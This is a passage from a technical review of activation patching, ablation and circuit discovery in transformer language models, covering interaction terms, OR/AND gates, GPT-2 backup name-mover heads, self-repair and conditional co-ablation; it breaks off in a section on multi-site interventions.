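| One of two heads that add 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Main head with a complete, silent backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The silent backup itself | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of three heads, any two suffice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component whose two routes cancel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative INT means a component matters less when the rest of the network is intact, and a positive INT means it matters more. The last three rows are the same as for a component that does nothing. Suppose a behavior needs any two of three heads. Noising one head leaves two, so the behavior remains, and denoising one supplies only one, so the behavior doesn't return. Patching each head in both directions therefore finds nothing, although noising any two together removes the behavior.

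The formula comes from medical statistics. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term expression and credits the underlying decomposition to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither does anything without the other, so the drug's direct effect and the effect through the protein alone are both zero, and the whole benefit comes from their interaction. Terminology varies in this literature. Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for what VanderWeele calls the pure indirect effect, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues use Pearl's term for the noising effect.

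Their description of INT as something extra that noising picks up depends on a convention. If we swap the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the noising and denoising effects trade places and change sign, while INT stays the same. Each effect measures the component's importance against one particular background, so neither is its true importance. Computing INT takes one more run per component than noising alone.

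### Five heads in GPT-2

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the John and Mary task, which researchers call indirect object identification. The corrupted prompts used new names and repeated none of them. Earlier researchers had mapped a circuit of 26 heads for this task and worked out what each did. Five of those heads show how much the choice of direction matters:

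| Head (layer, number) | Role | PIE | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | copies the right name to the output | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | lowers the score of the right name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

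L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads by denoising effect but twelfth by noising effect. L9H6 ranks second by denoising and 142nd by noising, and a researcher who only noised it would conclude that it works against the right answer. L8H6 ranks 133rd by denoising and first by noising. No name occurs twice in the corrupted prompt, so restoring a head that deals with the repeated name has almost no effect unless the heads it works with are also in their clean state.

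L9H9's numbers are close to those of Mueller's flattening neuron, where each of the two inputs has a PIE of 2.8, an INT of −2.6 and a noising effect of 0.2. But a head with a negative INT is not necessarily a backup. Several heads with this pattern did not take over when the researchers knocked out the main copying heads. These figures are also averages. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the denoising effect varied between prompts by more than its mean, so one pair of prompts could easily have given a different ranking.

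### When the two directions agree

The size of INT depends on three quantities. Switching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes M's output by a vector δ_M and everything else in the residual stream at that point by δ_B. If z′ is the stream in the corrupted run, the later layers receive z′, z′ + δ_M, z′ + δ_B and z′ + δ_M + δ_B in the four runs. These vectors are the corners of a parallelogram, and the denoising and noising effects are the changes in the model's output along two opposite sides.

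If the later layers respond linearly over this region, the two changes are equal and INT is zero. Otherwise INT depends on how strongly the response curves:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the largest curvature in the parallelogram)

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the parallelogram. INT is therefore zero if the component has the same activation on both prompts, if everything around it has the same value on both, or if the effects of the two changes on the output add up. The first condition explains why a silent backup has an INT of zero.

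Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked the formula by gradually moving the activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, and INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. They also used Spearman's rank correlation to compare how noising and denoising rank all the heads in a model. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

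| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement (one word changes between singular and plural) | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name identification, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name identification, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name identification, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
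| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree when the two prompts are nearly the same and diverge when the prompts differ more. A rank correlation counts every head equally, including the many with almost no effect, so a value of 0.15 doesn't prove that the two methods disagree about the heads that matter most. In GPT-2 small, the two methods do disagree about those heads, as the five heads above show.

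Researchers could keep INT small by always using nearly identical prompts, but they would then miss components. Noising ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26 when the only change is a swap of the two names, but one of them, L5H5, ranks second when all the names are new. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) makes a similar point about medicine, where statisticians often treat INT as a nuisance even though it can carry clinically useful information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt this view and recommend reporting INT instead of trying to eliminate it.

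### Why single scores don't predict joint effects

Most circuit studies score components one at a time and then ablate or keep a whole set of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved how the two kinds of measurement relate. Let Y(C) be the output of the clean run after noising every component in the set C, so that Y(∅) is the ordinary clean output. Then

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ noising effect(M) + Σ xINT(T)

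The first sum runs over the components in C, and the second runs over every group T of two or more of them. The joint effect is thus the sum of the single effects plus a correction for each pair, each triple and each larger group. For a pair, the correction is

xINT(A, B) = Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅)

and for a group T of any size it is −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T.

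In the either-suffices case, the two single effects are 0 and the correction is +1, so the joint effect is 1. When both heads are needed, the single effects are 1 each and the correction is −1, so the joint effect is again 1. Redundancy makes xINT positive, which is the reverse of INT's sign. For the three heads of which any two suffice, the single effects are all 0, each of the three pairs contributes +1, and the triple contributes −2, for a total of 1.

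A set of n components has n single effects but 2ⁿ − n − 1 corrections, or about 67 million for the 26-head circuit in GPT-2. Single scores don't determine any of these corrections. For example, noising one head at a time has zero effect both when either of two heads is sufficient and when neither does anything, but noising both heads together has an effect of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Denoising single heads would distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't distinguish the two-out-of-three network from three heads that do nothing.

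Trained models also have sizable corrections. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small assigns higher scores to endings above 32. An earlier study had described the first few MLP layers as a chain in which later layers mostly build on earlier ones. In a pure chain, ablating one layer deprives the next of its input, so ablating the next layer too should lower the score by less than ablating it alone would, and xINT should be negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative xINT for most pairs, but not for MLPs 1 and 2. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, while ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. This means that each layer partly compensates when the other is ablated, an effect that neither single ablation can show.

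Pairwise corrections also separate relationships that INT does not distinguish. In the name task, the heads that detect the repeated name and the heads that lower the right name's score both have a positive INT. All 36 pairs between the detecting heads and the four steering heads (the group that includes L8H6) have a negative xINT, as in a chain. All eight pairs between the steering heads and the two that lower the right name's score have a positive xINT. Ablating L8H6 reduces the harm L10H7 does from 1.25 logits to 0.62, so ablating both heads reduces performance by more than the sum of their separate effects, which isn't redundancy in the usual sense. To interpret the sign of xINT correctly, one therefore needs to know whether each component helps or harms.

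### Patching measures a contrast, ablation measures a level

INT arises because the later layers of a network are nonlinear. Abdallah Khemais, in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, showed that patching and ablation can disagree even in a model with no interactions at all. In his idealized network, each component i writes an amount α_i(x) along a fixed direction on input x, and the final score is a weighted sum of these amounts plus everything else:

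s(x) = base(x) + Σ β_i α_i(x)

The network gives one answer if s is positive and the other if it is negative. Take a donor input x_A with a positive score and a receiver x_B with a negative one. Patching component i from the donor into the receiver changes the receiver's score by

β_i (α_i(x_A) − α_i(x_B))

while ablating the component in the receiver changes it by

−β_i α_i(x_B)

Patching measures the difference between what the component writes on the two inputs, while ablation measures how much it writes on one of them. The size of one effect does not bound the size of the other. A component that writes the same large amount on every input has a large ablation effect but no patching effect. If a component writes nothing on the receiver, ablating it there has no effect, but patching it may have a large one.

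Khemais then constructs a case in which patching any single component flips the answer but ablating any single component does not. In the three-component version, the base is 0.5 on both inputs, every weight β is 1, and each component writes 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver. The donor's score is 3.5 and the receiver's is −1. Patching one component into the receiver adds 1.5, which raises its score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating one adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5 and the answer unchanged. The construction works for any number of components above one.

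The disagreement here depends partly on what we count as an effect, since each ablation changes the score but not the answer. Still, Khemais's network shows that patching a site can more than restore the behavior while ablating it does little, even with no repair mechanism. Researchers who see this pattern often suspect that other components have repaired the damage.

The difference between ablation and patching comes from the replacement value, not from the method of ablation. Khemais ablates a component by editing its output weights so that it can no longer write in certain directions. He proves that for a single component this is equivalent to removing the same directions from its activation, and in five trained networks the two methods agreed to within 0.000008 logits.

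### Khemais's tests on trained networks

Khemais trained five small transformers, each with four layers and four heads per layer, on a lookup task. The network reads three key-value pairs, a marker and one more token, and must output the value of a key. The marker indicates whether the last token is the key itself or a disguised version that the network must decode before looking it up.

In another network trained on this task, patching one MLP output restored a median of 104% of the difference between the two formats and flipped the answer on 85% of the test pairs. Ablating the same site left 57% of answers correct. This is the suggestive case mentioned in the first section, and it fits the theorem.

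In another network, the effect of a single ablation was a poor guide to the effect of a joint one. Removing a direction from one head's weights made the network treat plain keys as disguised ones on 93% of inputs, while it still handled disguised keys correctly 96% of the time. When Khemais also ablated the MLP in the same layer, the network handled plain keys correctly 99.7% of the time but failed to decode disguised keys on 97.7% of inputs.

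According to the idealized theory, this reversal can't happen if both ablations cleanly remove the difference between the formats. Khemais derived a tolerance for small departures from that condition, but only 10% of the measured cases fell within it. The ablated networks gave both formats the answer the theory predicted in 44.5% of cases, so the tolerance is much stricter than necessary.

He also measured the interaction in each ablation, which is the gap between the score predicted by treating components as independent and the score of the network with edited weights. The simple theory tended to predict the network's answers less often when this gap was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. In the first 14, a cutoff appeared to separate the ablations that the theory described well from the rest, but he withdrew it after nine of the 39 violated it. A second task with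 a smaller network gave a correlation of −0.90 over 15 ablations, but only after he relaxed his rule for which components to include. These networks are tiny, with vocabularies of 10 to 14 tokens, and the results don't provide a threshold for other models.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, extended the analysis to components in different layers. For edits to two layers, the between-layer part of the interaction has the same four-term form as INT, with each edit switched on or off. In the small networks, the median size of this part was 0.59 logits. The median sum of the within-layer interactions was 0.31 logits, but the median total was 0.30, because the two parts often cancelled. Measuring the interaction within each layer is therefore not enough to determine the size of the total interaction.

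The same work also tests Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open-weight language model not trained for this purpose. For each of five pairs of names in the John and Mary task, Khemais searched 364 heads and MLP layers for a circuit of up to six sites that would carry the answer from one prompt to the other. Four of the five searches restored at least 96% of the effect. One head appeared in all five circuits and another in four, but each of the other 16 sites appeared in at most three.

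He then set every site in each circuit to zero. The effects of patching and ablating the same circuit differed by 0.22 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. For the names Anna and Mike, patching the six sites restored the answer completely. But zeroing them left 76% of the original score difference between the two prompts, so the model could largely distinguish the prompts without those sites.

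Khemais calls the result mixed. In the other four cases, zeroing the circuit reduced the difference to between 17% and 40% of its original size. The theory doesn't predict how large the gap between patching and ablation should be, so finding a gap in all five cases confirms it only weakly. Five pairs of names in one model are also too small a sample to show how common such redundancy is.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

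Chen and colleagues examined how these asymmetries affect algorithms that search for circuits automatically. Noising can miss part of an OR gate and denoising can miss part of an AND gate, though how much is missed depends on how the algorithm searches.

They demonstrated this with a one-layer model in which two heads each write 1 and a final unit computes the output from their sum, x. ReLU returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

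- AND gate: output = ReLU(x − 1), which is 1 when both heads are active and 0 when only one is.
- OR gate: output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is 1 when at least one head is active.
- ADDER gate: output = ReLU(x), with the second head writing 1.5 instead of 1, so the output is 2.5, 1.5, 1 or 0.

They ran three search algorithms on it. One of them, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. On the OR gate with noising, ACDC removes the first head, and the output doesn't change, so the head stays out. Removing the second head then changes the output, so ACDC restores that head. ACDC therefore returns only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the search order.

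EdgePruning learns a mask over all connections at once and also finds only one of the two heads; which one depends on its starting values. EAP estimates the effect of each removal from the slope of the output in the unmodified run. When both heads of the OR gate are active, this slope is zero for each, so EAP finds neither. With denoising, all three algorithms find both heads of the OR gate, but ACDC and EdgePruning find only one head of the AND gate, and EAP finds none.

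This affects two standard tests of a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behavior on its own, and complete if removing it from the model destroys the behavior. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. A researcher can therefore find a circuit that reproduces a behavior perfectly, delete it, and still see the behavior, because the other connection from each OR gate remains.

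Their remedy is to search with both noising and denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two searches must return about the same number of connections. Otherwise, the larger set will include ADDER connections that the smaller set missed, and the method will mislabel them as AND or OR.

They applied the method to GPT-2 small on name identification, choosing a later year, and grammatical agreement. On the name task, removing one connection from a supposed OR gate changed the output very little. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising damaged performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For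 EdgePruning circuits of 5,000 connections on the name task, the average number of differences between two runs fell by about 510.

The connections into an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one of the steering heads. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. This is evidence that, at least for this task, redundancy in GPT-2 consists partly of several heads with the same function.

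It is unclear how common each gate is. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while EdgePruning found mostly ADDER connections, so the proportions depend on the algorithm as well as the model. ADDER gates contributed most to the output under every method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are no more faithful than those found by noising, and that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

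The gate labels also depend on a cutoff. Head L9H9, with effects of 2.575 and 0.294, would count as part of an OR gate under a strict threshold and an ADDER gate under a loose one. A single neuron that needs any two of its three inputs is not an AND, OR or ADDER gate, although Chen and colleagues state that these gates can represent any circuit. Noising or denoising one input at a time does not reveal the neuron's dependence on its inputs, while a greedy search like ACDC would find two of the three.

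### Benchmarks with known circuits rarely contain redundancy

Nobody knows GPT-2's full mechanism, so researchers can't easily tell whether a search has missed part of it. One alternative is Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so that the correct circuit is known in advance. But compiled transformers look unnatural because most of their weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to imitate them. Their benchmark, *InterpBench*, contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs.

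Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed INT for all 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output. This is because Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream. An operation reads only the variables it needs, so patching one variable can interact with another variable only if some operation combines the two, for example by comparing two counts.

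These measurements describe the compiled programs, not the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained to imitate them. Those networks could have developed interactions of their own, but the training method makes redundancy unlikely. It repeatedly patches matching components in the compiled program and the trained network and penalizes the network if the two outputs differ, so it would penalize a backup that restored the original answer after a patch. It also patches components outside the intended circuit and penalizes any change in the output. The one network not based on a compiled program implements a simplified version of GPT-2's name circuit, with a detecting head, a steering head and a copying head, but no backups.

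Researchers nevertheless use InterpBench to rank search algorithms. Gupta and colleagues used it to show that ACDC performs better than an older method and that the basic version of EAP performs poorly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extended the benchmark by applying the same procedure to 30 more programs. Only eight yielded usable networks, and most of the other networks failed to reproduce their program's behavior after training. When INT is zero, noising and denoising give every component the same score, so a search that uses only noising does no worse on most of the compiled programs, even if it would miss half of every OR gate in a language model.

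## Knockout experiments: backup heads and self-repair

The best-studied example of redundancy in a trained language model comes from the name task in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped the 26-head circuit for this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Most surprisingly, they found that the model could still do the task without the heads that seemed to matter most.

### The name movers and their backups

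Across 100,000 sentences like the one about John and Mary, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. After the detecting and steering heads have ruled out the repeated name, three late heads that Wang and colleagues called the name movers (L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0) copy the other name to the output.

The researchers found them by working backward from the output. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the logits with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names, keeping the other heads fixed. For three heads, this caused a large drop. These heads gave an average of 59% of their attention to the right name. When they simulated each of these heads attending to a single name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an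 average head.

To check whether they had missed any copies, they knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same structure but three random names. This removes the information about which name is right but keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated their search on the damaged model. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. They kept the eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they called arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two copy both names equally, one attends more to the first mention of the wrong name, and one attends to the second mention of the wrong name and pushes the output away from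 that name.

The MLP layers gave a similar result. Knocking out any single layer after the first had little effect, but knocking out all of these later layers together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The later layers could be backing each other up or each adding a little, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

A circuit without the backup heads reproduced the model's behavior about as well as one with them. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for missing parts by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. The gap was small when they removed random heads or whole groups of heads. But a search for the removals that produced the largest gap found differences of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference, which shows that the circuit is incomplete even with its eight backup heads.

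### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

"The Hydra Effect" gave the model factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt, averaged over 15 replacement prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large,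 because replacing a layer's output removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLP layers that normally push the top answer's logit down pushed it down less. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, though they noted that the repair is only partial on average.

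Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single heads in several families of models. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the model's own training data. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

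If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored the other 0.3 through self-repair. For each head, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in every model family they tested.

On average the repair was incomplete, so ablating these heads still lowered the logit slightly. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. They rejected any simple rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70%", the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite. A null result on a handful of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant, but over many prompts, ablating an important head will usually have some measurable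 effect.

### Where the compensation comes from

Part of this repair involves no backup at all. Before converting the residual stream into logits, the model divides it by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head whose output goes straight to the final residual stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

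change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ on selected tokens for one head in Pythia-160M. It was above 1 on 91% of the tokens when they replaced the head's output with its value on other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. They estimate that rescaling may explain about 30% of self-repair.

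Some repair happens because components that normally lower the answer's logit stop doing so, as McGrath and colleagues saw in the late MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced this effect to small sets of neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head L10H7, which normally lowers the logit difference in favor of the right name, raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are knocked out.

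Measurements by Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a rough idea of the proportions. They set the three name movers in GPT-2 small to zero and recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

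The backups gained about 1.1 logits and the other heads about 1.2, so roughly half of the compensation came from heads that Wang and colleagues had not labeled as backups, including L10H7. The overall logit difference fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Wang and colleagues reported a drop of only 5%, but they used different prompts and replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros.

It is less clear why networks repair themselves. Dropout isn't necessary, since the DeepMind model repairs itself without it, although dropout may have strengthened the effect in GPT-2. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favor the idea that each layer refines a running prediction, in which case later layers would do whatever an earlier one left undone. Wang and colleagues remarked that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but parts with different jobs across all text may overlap on one narrow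 task.

### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups by hand, using what they knew about the task. Gong and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic score. It starts from a primary set of heads that the researcher supplies, here the three name movers, and tests every other head as follows:

1. Run the intact model, then run it with the candidate head set to zero. The change in the logits is the head's ordinary effect.
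2. Set the whole primary set to zero and run the model, then do the same with the candidate at zero as well. The change between these two runs is the head's effect in the damaged model.
3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

If z(M) stands for the logits after ablating the set M, S now stands for the primary set and u for the candidate, then

score(u) = E[z(S) − z(S and u)] − E[z(nothing) − z(u)]

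E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, computed for each prompt and then averaged. E ignores changes that move all logits equally, since those don't affect the output probabilities, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. A backup head scores high because its effect grows, while a head whose effect stays the same scores zero, whether it is important or irrelevant.

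Gong and colleagues prove that some scores computed from the intact model can't do this. Their example has a primary component q, which is 1 when present and 0 when ablated, and two other heads, b and n, which both have an activation of 1. The logits are

base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is a fixed vector that favors some tokens over others. As long as q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Head b therefore has no ablation effect and a gradient of zero. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula. Any score based on a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must give b and n the same value. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b, so ablating b removes w, while ablating n still does nothing.

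In GPT-2, the researchers measured how well different scores rank the eight documented backup heads above the other heads in the group of 141 outside the primary set. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score, intact model | 0.665 |
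| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Activity that rises and falls with the name movers', intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, intact model | 0.96 |

The last two rows show that the intact model contains enough information to find these backups, but not in the three measurements that the proof covers. Using that information requires knowing which heads are the name movers or what they attend to. Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight backups were among the score's top eight heads, and about six were in its top 20.

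Two controls support the method. In the first, Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random groups of three heads and selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Using these groups as the primary set gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is damaged. In the second, fixing the normalization factor at its value in the intact model raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain the result.

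To test whether the eight backup heads cause the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so they couldn't respond to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by the score lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. But freezing eight heads chosen by correlated activity lowered it by 1.97, although only three of them were documented backups. A large drop therefore shows that a set of heads matters in the damaged model, but not that those heads are the backups.

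The joint ablations are the most direct evidence of redundancy:

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate drops | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Even then, the model kept about half of its original logit difference, so other heads must also be able to supply the name.

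The score did less well on other mechanisms. Gong and colleagues removed four primary sets, including the induction heads and the steering heads, and tested each with three forms of prompt. They measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair by freezing that head alone. The rank correlation between this contribution and the score was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but averaged only 0.123.

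Nobody has documented backup heads in the eight other models they studied, which range from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.1 8B. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads, then looked for the ten further heads whose removal would do the most damage. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in all eight models, but heads chosen by single ablation in the intact model did even more in three. Averaged over model families, the gradient-based score, which had reached only 0.665 in GPT-2, did slightly better than conditional co-ablation. One possible reason is that most of these induction heads work in parallel, so they can be detected in the intact model, and few act as backups.

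### Reserves and parallel contributors

The same distinction applies to the eight backups in GPT-2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised each of them twice, once in the otherwise intact model and once with the three name movers already noised. The table gives the resulting drop in the logit difference, so a negative number means the head had been reducing that difference.

| Head | Description by Wang and colleagues | Name movers present | Name movers ablated |
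|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H1 | like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L9H0 | like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H6 | like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L10H2 | copies both names | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H9 | copies both names | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| L11H2 | prefers the wrong name | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L9H7 | writes against the wrong name's second mention | 0.34 | 0.36 |

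L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 have the same effect whether or not the name movers are knocked out, so they aren't backups in the sense of components that matter much more once another is gone. L10H10 and L10H1 make small contributions in parallel with the name movers, while L9H0 has almost no effect in either condition. L9H7's effect also hardly changes. L10H2 and L11H2 account for about four fifths of the total increase, and neither is among the four heads that behave like name movers. A head's normal behavior was therefore a poor guide to whether it would take over.

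How Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads explains part of this. They selected heads by the size of each head's effect after the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown, so a head that had contributed all along could pass the 2% cutoff. They also measured only each head's direct effect on the logits, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect, in which later heads could offset a head's larger direct contribution.

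This also makes the AUC of 0.941 harder to interpret, since some of the eight heads that conditional co-ablation was supposed to find may not be reserves. Gong and colleagues partly addressed the problem by building a second list of five dormant heads from the intact model alone, using attention patterns, a copying test and direct contributions. Three of the five were among the original eight. On this list, conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983, while single ablation reached 0.444, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

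### A search that found no backup

Researchers cannot find a backup for every behavior. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models tell living agents from inanimate causes. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". The researchers looked for the smallest circuit in each of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B that restored at least 85% of the difference between such sentences. The circuit used 1.7% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models.

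Punzo and colleagues then deleted the whole circuit and searched the remaining connections for another one. The best candidate in any model restored less than 0.05% of the effect. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best candidate restored less than 6%. They conclude that there is no strong, compact backup, but they don't rule out one that is spread over many connections or one that a different search would find.

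Their simplest ablation is more informative than the search. When they noised only the top 20 connections and ran the rest of the model on the original sentence, less than 6% of the effect remained, so no backup, compact or spread out, had made up for the loss. However, one of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and cutting it could disable a backup along with the main mechanism. The search after deleting the whole circuit has the same weakness. GPT-2's backup name movers presumably get information about which name is repeated from the same earlier heads as the name movers do. If Wang and colleagues had removed those heads too, they might have found no backups either.

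### Choosing what to remove first

Knockout experiments of this kind start from components that researchers already believe to be important. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs this primary set and that finding one is a separate problem. The set can be incomplete, since the method still reached an AUC of 0.94 when given only one name mover. Adding four irrelevant heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74, so the set does need to contain few irrelevant heads.

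In GPT-2, researchers could identify the name movers because these heads write the answer directly into the logits. Redundant components further upstream may affect the output only through other components, so measuring direct effects would miss them. If noising them one at a time also changes nothing, a researcher has no obvious place to start looking for them.

One could try each head in turn as the primary set. Based on the running times Gong and colleagues report, this would take about seven minutes for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and about two days for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. It would find a head that covers for one other head, but it could miss a head that responds only when several others are ablated. L11H2 may be such a head, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its effect changed by only 0.01 logits when they ablated L9H9, the strongest name mover by denoising,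 but by 0.60 when they ablated all three name movers.

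## Interventions on many sites at once

When patching one site at a time finds nothing, patching several in the same run can reveal causes that the single patches missed. This works only if the joint patch takes effect and the set of sites isn't so large that removing any set of that size would break the model. Two null results from 2026 show how much the outcome depends on the experiment's design.

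### Two null results

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* found no layer in LLaMA-2 13B or Mistral 7B where a patch reliably recovers the correct token after a wrong one. The experiment used 300 questions, each with a right and a wrong one-token answer. Each model processed every question once with the right answer appended and once with the wrong one. The patch replaced the residual stream entering one layer of the wrong-answer run with its value from the right-answer run. On a scale where 1 is complete recovery, Mistral averaged 0.32 on questions that require a specialist rule, with a standard deviation of 0.96.

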